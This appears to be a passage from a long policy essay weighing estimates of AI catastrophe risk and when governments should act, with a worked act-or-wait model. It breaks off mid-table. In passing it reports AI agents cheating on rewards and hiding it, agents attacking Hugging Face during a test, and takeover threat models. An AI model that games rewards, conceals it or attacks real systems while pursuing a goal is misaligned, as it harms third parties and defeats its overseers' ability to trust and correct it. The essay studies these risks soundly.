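This evidence mostly concerns arrival. He bases the second forecast on how companies train AI agents. Companies reward agents for high scores, and some agents have learned to cheat and hide it. When developers penalise cheating, the agents sometimes cheat more cleverly. He also doubts that companies would notice in time. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes his view that methods of risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough.

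Christiano says he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability, so any number is a subjective opinion. Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Christiano's expertise is a good reason to examine his evidence, but the jump from 4% to about 10% shows how unstable even an expert's estimate can be.

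### The record of long-range forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) examined forecasts of military technology that looked 20 to 30 years ahead and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.76 out of 1. So long-range forecasting is not hopeless, but most of these forecasts concerned improvements to familiar kinds of technology, and none concerned a technology that might help to design its own successors.

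Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, expected machines to be able to do any human work within 20 years. Forty years later, according to Brundage, a collection of essays on the next 25 years of AI mentioned neural networks only in passing. Within a decade, neural networks dominated the field. Christiano once expected much slower progress than he did in 2023. In Patel's interview that year, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave very advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040.

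By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check some of the tournament's short-term predictions. That July, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated scores on several benchmarks. Across all subjects, though, neither group was clearly more accurate.

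*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI automating AI research during 2027, and in one of its two endings AI kills humanity. When the group graded its own predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had gone at roughly 65% of the pace described, although most of the less numerical predictions were on schedule. This was a self-assessment, but the result was unfavourable to the group. By November 2026, Zvi judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

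A benchmark forecast tests whether someone understands how fast AI is improving, but the risk of extinction also depends on how AI systems behave, how well developers can supervise them and what governments do. The experts' Olympiad forecasts were better than the superforecasters', which counts in favour of their view of when advanced AI will arrive, but doesn't show that they are right to think extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters do. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how much existential risk they expected.

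Waiting does not help much either. Suppose that one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.01%. The chance of surviving ten years is:

- 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, if the first is right
- 0.9999¹⁰, or about 99.9%, if the second is right

Ten years without extinction would shift the odds between the two forecasters by only about 10%, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. If extinction did occur, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

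### Chains of premises

Some philosophers try to improve on a single guess by dividing the question into parts. The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. It has six steps, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. His original probabilities were:

1. By 2070, developers will know how to build AI that plans, acts strategically and outperforms people at important tasks, and will be able to afford it (65%).
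2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Building aligned versions will be much harder than building misaligned ones that people still want to use (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This will continue until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

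Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

This method lets a critic say which step is wrong, but long chains produce small numbers even when every step seems reasonable. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and six at 50% multiply to 1.6%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, warns of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people divide a claim into many stages and forget how much they would have learned by the time they reached the later ones. For example, if AI systems have already resisted alignment and caused a trillion dollars of damage, the chance that they will go further is much higher than it seems today.

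Ignoring such connections can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that the six steps depend on one hidden fact, such as whether alignment is hard, and that it is equally likely to be hard or easy. If every step has a 95% chance in the hard case and a 65% chance in the easy one, the average for each step is still 80%. But the chance of the whole chain is:

½ × (0.95⁶ + 0.65⁶) ≈ 41%

For comparison, independent steps would give 26%. With 90% and 10% in the two cases, each step averages 50%, but the whole chain has a chance of about 27%, instead of the 1.6% it would have if the steps were independent. Carlsmith's steps are conditional, so his method allows for this dependence in principle, but people who fill in the numbers still have to imagine each condition properly.

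A chain of steps also covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain does not include a terrorist who uses AI to make a virus, or a dictator who uses it to rule forever. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. But an argument may also leave out a step at which people could intervene, which would make its estimate too high.

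### Ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive over the next few thousand years. They describe four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Some AI systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

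Each of the four works like a layer of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail. Destruction here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI merely holding political control.

Someone who gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of working, assuming the previous ones have failed, gets a total risk of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. An optimist who gives each layer 90% gets one in 10,000, while a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%. The philosophers think the optimist is unreasonably confident and that the risk is at least 5%. They argue that if the first two layers together have at most an 80% chance of working, anyone who puts the total risk below 5% has to give the other two together at least a 75% chance.

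Asking for survival stories is fair to both sides, because people who think humanity will be fine then have to say why. Scientific barriers look less promising after the progress of 2026, and a ban would need nearly every government to cooperate. But how one divides up the future still affects the answer as much as many of the estimates do. With 50% for every part, four layers give a 6.25% chance of catastrophe, while a chain of six steps gives 1.6%. Cappelen and colleagues mention a possible fifth layer for other ways to survive, which at 50% would halve their figure.

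The layers can also affect one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI defeats the same safety system. In this story, success in one layer weakens another, an effect that someone who estimated each layer separately would miss. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

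### The case against using these probabilities

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as an insurer counts accidents among similar drivers, but nobody has a record of similar species that built superintelligence. The second is to calculate from a theory, as an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI will develop. The third is to rely on a forecaster's judgement, but nobody can check whether a forecaster has any skill at predicting rare or unique events.

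They also argue that a democratic government should be able to explain to its citizens why it restricts their freedom. In their view, a probability estimate is not a good enough reason if reasonable people can reject it and nobody can show that it is better than an estimate a hundred times smaller. This objection does not depend on the risk being low. Christiano agrees with them that there is no model and no set of comparable cases, and the evidence about answer formats and numbers of steps also supports them.

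Their argument is weaker as a reason to disregard the risk. A government that does nothing has also made a judgement, that the risk is too small or too uncertain to justify acting. Governments often must decide without reliable probabilities, as when they prepare for war with a particular country. Nordmann's demand for evidence about present conditions is useful because people can check some parts of the case for the risk, such as whether AI agents break rules, even if they cannot check the overall probability.

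### Thorstad on runaway growth

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad disputes one step in the argument for catastrophe, the claim that AI will improve itself so quickly that it soon far exceeds human intelligence. He argues that this claim needs very strong evidence because it requires growth to keep accelerating over a long period, and he gives several reasons to expect that growth won't do so.

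Good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process can also go only as fast as its slowest part. If AI did half the work of AI research instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. Chips, electricity and factories have physical limits too. Thorstad also points out that in areas such as chess, enormous growth in computing power has brought only steady improvement.

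The dispute is about how long each doubling of capability takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first takes 12 months. If every later doubling takes 80% as long as the previous one, five doublings take about 40 months, and in theory an infinite number would take only 60. If each takes 25% longer, five doublings take about 98 months and progress keeps slowing. Doublings get shorter as AI researchers improve and longer as the problems get harder.

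An essay in Persuasion makes the more basic objection that intelligence is a range of abilities, not one measurable quantity, so it makes little sense to say that a machine will exceed human intelligence. It also argues that virtually all processes of improvement level off. Both points may be true without ruling out a takeover. The dangerous system Leonard Dung describes, for example, would only have to surpass humans in particular areas such as hacking, and improvement could level off far above the human level. Thorstad's argument is stronger because he gives reasons to expect the obstacles fairly soon, although he doesn't claim to show exactly where progress would stop.

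### The evidence from inside Anthropic

METR studied AI-assisted research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty.

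This is evidence against the view that AI will not speed up its own development. METR also saw no major bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study and was not confident. Some forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

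But the findings also give Thorstad some support. In informal polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Even half that gain would exceed the speedup of the company as a whole, which only doubled its pace. This gap is what one would expect if other parts of the work were holding the company back. People still direct the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing some signs that fully autonomous work will play a larger role soon.

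Nobody can tell from a single doubling of speed, either, whether later doublings will come faster or slower, which is what Thorstad and his opponents disagree about. The measure covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they should need to.

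### Incidents and the price of being wrong

Better evidence about whether advanced AI will arrive changes the estimate of catastrophe less than people might expect. If Carlsmith's probability of arrival rises from 65% to 95% and his other probabilities stay the same, his estimate of catastrophe rises from about 5% to 7.5%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how AI systems will behave and whether people can stop them.

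When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they showed that AI systems will sometimes attack real targets while pursuing a goal in a test. This makes Carlsmith's fourth step more plausible, although the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that this and similar incidents that year caused "very small-scale harms". He thinks that more powerful systems could do irreversible damage in the same way. The incidents do not show that AI systems seek lasting power over people, or that they could keep it. Nor do they show how often such behaviour occurs, because nobody can count the cases that developers missed.

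The evidence supports taking the risk seriously but does not settle whether it is nearer 0.4% or 10%. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the policy. By the cautious calculation in Shulman and Thornley's programme, $10 billion of AI safety spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over a decade by about 0.0015 percentage points. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread evenly over the rest of the century, is about 0.05% per decade. To pay for itself, the spending would have to remove roughly 3% of the risk on that figure, or about 0.4% of the risk on the AI experts' figure. A person could accept either number and still support the research, if it works even moderately well.

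Suppose instead that halting the development of more capable AI for several years cost $10 trillion. At the same rate, the halt would have to lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points, about four times the superforecasters' estimate of the total risk for the century. No halt could be worth that much on these grounds if the superforecasters are right, but it could be well worth the cost if Christiano is right about the next year alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore most serious for the most expensive precautions, where a government would need to know which estimate is closer to the truth.

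## Acting early or waiting for evidence

A government that cannot tell whether the superforecasters or Christiano are closer to the truth could wait for better evidence. The third premise of the case for policy attention is that acting now achieves something that acting later would not. This is true of only some precautions. Countries may need years to negotiate a treaty, so they have to start well before they need it, but engineers may find a program easier to repair next year, when they have better tools.

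### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem with waiting for evidence in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they can see the harms, control has become "costly and slow" because of entrenchment, the process by which the rest of society adjusts to the technology. For example, a city with homes and shops built along motorways cannot easily give up cars, even if people later learn that exhaust fumes are harmful.

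Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that scholars of responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but neglect much of what Collingridge proposed to do about it. He thought error was unavoidable, so he looked for decisions that people could correct later. A decision is easy to correct if they can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. He called the expense of fixing it the control cost.

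Collingridge listed four signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A country with many small power stations loses some economies of scale, but it can close one that turns out to be dangerous.

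Collingridge also described a "hedging circle". Planners who fear a shortage of electricity build extra power stations, customers get used to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand seems to prove the planners right. AI companies could enter a similar circle if they built data centres for fear of falling behind and then needed ever more capable models to pay for them. Collingridge thought competition makes this worse, because rivals try to perfect the same technology and stop looking for alternatives.

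Frontier AI has at least two of the four signs, since it needs a lot of capital and specialised chips. It is more flexible in other ways. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in a day, though it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. AI may also become entrenched inside the companies that develop it, because a company that relied on its own models for research would find it expensive to stop using them.

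### Correction when the harm is irreversible

Human extinction is irreversible. Collingridge held that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. By that rule, nobody should build an AI system that might permanently escape control.

Developers may never face this as a single decision. Charles Lindblom, the political scientist who most influenced Collingridge's preference for small steps, accepted that small changes can add up to large ones. Each new AI model may be only a little more capable than the last, and developers can correct most of their mistakes along the way. But they might lose that ability without noticing, for example by coming to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems. A developer who wanted to follow Collingridge would therefore have to show, before each step, that it could still detect a serious fault and return to the previous model. Altman and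 Brockman's proposal to tie the first limit on capability to monitorability is close to this idea.

Restrictions can become entrenched too. A legislature can lift a pause, so a pause is much easier to correct than extinction. But an agency with sole control over advanced AI might be hard to dissolve, and a company that owed its monopoly to a licensing law would fight to keep that law. Collingridge's reasoning supports restrictions that expire unless legislators renew them.

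He also wanted rival interest groups to share power, each with a veto. The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the groups can't agree. A single objector can prevent a training run if developers need permission to start it, but can keep the run going if a regulator needs permission to stop it.

Genus and Stirling acknowledge that Collingridge never explained how to decide which people a technology affects, and that the small steps he recommended fit badly with problems such as global warming that call for urgent, large-scale change. Superintelligence might be another such problem, because developers may release the next model before anyone has learned much from the last.

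### The precautionary principle

A different tradition, the precautionary principle, starts from the potential harm. Its weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This doesn't help an official decide how much to spend.

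The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, requires people who propose an activity to show that it is acceptably safe. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence also puts the burden of proof on developers.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids creating any serious risk, can rule out every option. If a regulator demands years of tests on a new drug, some patients will die waiting for it. If the regulator approves the drug quickly, others may die of its side effects. The principle would prohibit both choices. Sunstein thought people miss this because they look at only one of the risks, usually the more vivid one. The same conflict arises with superintelligence, since building it might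 kill everyone, while never building it might leave people to die of diseases it could have cured.

Sunstein kept a narrower principle for catastrophes. When nobody can put a probability on the outcomes, he thinks it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst result is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. He adds that the regulator must still consider what the precaution costs and whether it creates new dangers. For irreversible harms, he also defends paying extra to keep options open, as an investor might pay for the right to buy a building next year.

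Maximin supports caution about superintelligence if humanity could survive the worst result of delay. Someone who shares Nick Bostrom's hope that superintelligence would protect people from other technologies may doubt that it could. During a ten-year delay, an engineered virus might cause the extinction that a safe superintelligence would have prevented. Both options then have the same worst result, and the only way to choose between them is to ask which is more likely to lead to it. This requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to avoid. Keeping a decision open is less vulnerable to this objection, because it requires only a judgement about which choice would be harder to undo.

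### An act-or-wait model

A simple two-period model, with invented numbers, illustrates what the choice between acting now and waiting depends on. Suppose a danger is real with probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs c and would remove a share a of the loss if taken now. A government could instead wait until it knows whether the danger is real and pay c only if it is, but by then the precaution would remove a share b.

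If the government acts now, it pays c for certain and still suffers part of the loss if the danger is real:

c + p(1 − a)L

If it waits, it pays nothing unless the danger is real:

p[c + (1 − b)L]

Acting now is better when the first total is smaller, which simplifies to:

c(1 − p) < p(a − b)L

The left side is the money the government can expect to waste by acting against a danger that turns out to be unreal. The right side is the extra harm it can expect to suffer by being late. With p = 0.05, L = 1,000, c = 10 and a = 0.5, the expected totals are:

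| Choice | Expected cost and loss |
|---|---|
| Never act | 50 |
| Act now | 35 |
| Wait, if the late precaution removes 20% of the loss (b = 0.2) | 40.5 |
| Wait, if it removes 40% (b = 0.4) | 30.5 |

The government should therefore act now if b is 0.2 and wait if b is 0.4. The two choices are equally good when b is 0.31. Two people who agree that the danger has a 5% chance of being real can still disagree about whether to act now because they differ on how well a late response would work.

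The cost of the precaution also matters. If it is 1 instead of 10, acting now is better even when b is 0.4. If b is zero because nothing would work later, waiting is the same as doing nothing, and the only question is whether the expected benefit of acting now exceeds the cost.

The model leaves out several things, some of which change the answer. For example, it assumes that the government will learn the truth in time. If there is only a 50% chance of a warning before the harm occurs, waiting with b = 0.4 costs 40.25 on average, and acting now becomes the better choice. Waiting is better only if the chance of a timely warning is above about 77%.

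It also assumes that the precaution costs the same later, which Collingridge denied. With b = 0.4, a rise in the later cost from 10 to 100 would eliminate the advantage of waiting. However, an early precaution may be badly designed because people know so little, or may itself do harm. Either would lower a. The government might also recover part of c by abandoning a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary.

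Collingridge would have disliked this model. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought that methods which reduce ignorance to a single probability are deeply misleading. The wide disagreement over the probability of an AI catastrophe gives his view some support. But the model is still useful for identifying where people disagree, because it separates doubts about the danger from doubts about the value of an early response.

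### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that society will have time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and diffusion, which is the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They argue that methods can improve suddenly but that diffusion takes decades.

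Electricity is their main historical example. It made little visible difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. More recently, the company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. These figures are now more than two years old.

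Slow diffusion would make a late response almost as good as an early one, so b would be close to a. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous behavior to show up in unimportant jobs first. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would be sent back to its designers long before anyone gave it control of a factory.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements reduced that to almost zero. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether leaders start one next decade. The asteroid comparison is helpful but optimistic, because astronomers had years to measure an object that was not changing, while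 AI researchers have to study systems that their colleagues are rapidly replacing.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It objects to setting speculative risks aside as a lower priority, and to waiting to address risks until they become more immediate. The first objection is only partly fair, since Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on the risks. But they do reject many of the early restrictions that people who fear superintelligence propose.

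The events of 2026 partly support Narayanan and Kapoor's view and partly count against it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped part of its work and repaired its systems, much as they would predict. But they expect harm to come mainly from deployment, and these agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against an accident inside a laboratory. METR's study of Anthropic also suggests that AI companies adopt their own models quickly, so diffusion has not taken decades in at least one industry.

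Instead of restriction, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from unpredictable shocks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they clarified that this applies to gradual, widespread harms as well as to catastrophes. Resilience includes hardening computer networks, screening orders for dangerous biological material and protecting the free press. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, such as requiring a licence to build powerful AI or banning the open release of models. They think such rules would be nearly impossible to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and would leave society dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect everyone, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In the model's terms, they think nonproliferation has a high c and a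 low, possibly negative, a.

That would be a good reason not to adopt it now, even if the danger is real. That reason is weaker against a short pause by a few leading developers, since the pause would not give any of them a lasting monopoly.

### Preparations that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once the two are similar in size, AI would account for most of the growth in total research effort.

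Human decision-making would not speed up to match a faster pace of events. If events had moved ten times faster, the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many problems should wait for better AI. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist searching by hand today will achieve very little compared with what AI will soon do. For such work, waiting is always better. But they find several kinds of exceptions.

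Some dangers may arrive before the AI that could help with them. A politician or a company's chief executive might use moderately advanced AI to seize power, and would then control any more advanced AI that came later. Early rules also tend to last, so opportunities to shape them can close. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons. Institutions are also slow to build, and even superintelligence might not greatly shorten the time that countries need to negotiate a treaty or replace an unsuitable leader.

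MacAskill and Moorhouse's most original example depends on the fact that neither the United States nor China yet knows which of them will lead in superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and wealth to a 20% chance of having all of it, so both have a reason to agree to share. Once the uncertainty ends, the winner no longer has that reason, and b falls to almost zero. Enforcing the agreement would be difficult because the winner might break it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

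They argue that much preparation would waste little if nothing happened, and compare it to home insurance, which nobody can buy once the house is on fire. The comparison suits some of their proposals, such as teaching civil servants to use AI or agreeing in advance that an intelligence explosion has begun when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. It is less apt for spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, which would be expensive whether or not the explosion came. They also suggest starting the explosion earlier so that it would unfold more slowly at its peak, but this would leave less time for the other preparations.

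MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of growth is the other weak point. A 25-fold increase in the effort of AI systems does not produce 25 times as many discoveries if researchers still have to wait for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress where experiments are expensive, but a critic such as David Thorstad would say they underestimate how much these delays matter.

### How much evidence is enough

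The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries led by Yoshua Bengio, called this problem the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. A government that acts on limited evidence may adopt ineffective or unnecessary measures. If it waits for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared when the harm occurs. The 2026 edition repeated the point and added that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, which is Collingridge's dilemma applied to regulation.

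In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the risks behind it should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They called for research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools. For example, a terrorist can already find some information about viruses in a library, so a regulator should ask how much a chatbot adds.

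Politicians and investors have made similar demands. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers advise companies against putting safety concerns in writing, because people suing the companies could use the documents. Rare disasters also produce no direct evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions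 before the launch that destroyed it.

A company can withhold evidence for good reasons and still leave the public less informed, as Anthropic did with parts of METR's report. A government that waits for published evidence may therefore never get it from companies.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's defence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had company ties that it did not disclose, and that a later disclaimer mentioned unlisted affiliations without naming them. These omissions are reasons to read the article carefully, but they do not make its argument wrong. The historical cases are also selective, because tobacco, acid rain and the ozone hole were all real dangers. A fair comparison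 would include warnings that turned out to be false. Unlike with tobacco, some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that make it.

The best contribution from Casper and his co-authors is their distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, as when a government bans a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, as when a government requires a label listing the ingredients. Casper and his co-authors accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But it is a reason not to postpone labels, because people gain more from information when they know less.

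Casper and his colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, have outsiders assess the risks, report serious incidents and document how they would shut a system down. By their count, in February 2025 the EU was the only one of seven jurisdictions with a law on incident reporting, and none fully required outside assessments. Some of the seven have passed laws since. The paperwork would burden small firms most, but the measures are aimed mainly at frontier developers.

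The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his colleagues apply their high standard only to policies that commit a government heavily, and they also call for incident reporting and monitoring. Casper and colleagues mainly object that the 2024 article gave regulators no definite role in that reporting or monitoring. A revised version of the article, published in *Science* in 2025 with Narayanan among its 20 authors, treats producing evidence faster as a task for policy.

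### Measures that both camps accept

The group behind *AI 2027* expects superintelligence to be possible within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual change. Yet Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) agreed on several policies in a joint November 2025 article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They want developers to be more open, with independent auditors checking them and governments able to follow their work. They also think nobody should let AI improve itself without outside scrutiny.

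Taken together with the other proposals, the agreement looks like this:

| Subject | What people in both camps accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Developers should report serious failures, and the law should protect staff who reveal them | How much an incident in a test proves about the danger |
| Outside testing | Independent experts should examine the most powerful models | Whether a bad result should block release or further training |
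| Automated AI research | Governments should know when it is happening | Whether to slow it before it has caused serious harm |
| Access to powerful AI | A few people or companies should not control it all | Whether developers should openly release the most capable models |

The measures in the middle column are a small burden compared with a halt in development, and they make a timely warning more likely. In the model, raising the chance of a warning from 50% to 80% makes waiting slightly better than acting now when b is 0.4. People who oppose expensive restrictions therefore have a particular reason to support incident reporting, because it makes waiting safer, and so do people who want restrictions, because the reports may help them persuade others.

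The two camps agree on outside testing but disagree about what should happen when a model fails. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest making release conditional on tests for alignment and dangerous capabilities, and Amodei would let regulators block training inside a company. Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting freedom on disputed grounds. Their objection is strongest against a licence based on a forecast, and much weaker when an independent tester has watched a particular model break out of its restricted environment, because the regulator can then cite something the model did. A law could require testing now and specify which results would stop a training run, and the developer could not relax those terms by itself. The two camps would still have to settle which results are serious enough, and whether a developer may continue while it disputes them.

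## The costs of attending to distant catastrophe: present harms, concentrated power and delayed benefits

A law that lets a regulator stop a training run may prevent a disaster, but it also takes up lawmakers' time, gives an agency power over a whole industry and may postpone useful medicines. The fourth premise of the case for policy attention is that such costs are proportionate to the reduction in risk. Critics often treat these costs as a single objection, although people who worry about biased software usually want more regulation of AI today and people who hope that AI will cure cancer often want less.

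### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Jack Stilgoe, who helped develop the four dimensions of responsible innovation, thinks that catastrophe gets too much attention. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, cites Stilgoe's 2024 article in *Science* for the complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room". *Nature* made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk "are not constructive".

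In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues accept that the risk of extinction deserves serious attention, but they call for a "wide-angle lens" that also takes in what AI is already doing. In one preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. Other people suffer because they are missing from the data. By a 2018 estimate, an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while one in Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, generated none. A system trained on such data will probably serve Mozambicans badly.

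Jecker and her co-authors also argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant germs, which they think are at least as likely to threaten human existence. The demand for consistency is fair, but a government could meet it by doing more about nuclear weapons.

O'Shaughnessy (2023) applies the argument to policy in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. He was a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank. He says governments could in theory address both kinds of risk, but limited attention, money and political capital force them to choose. His main example is the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI developers in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they largely exempted the products that companies were already selling.

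The distraction argument is partly psychological, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that part in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

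The headlines about existential risk worked as intended. They raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If such stories distract people, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
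|---|---|---|
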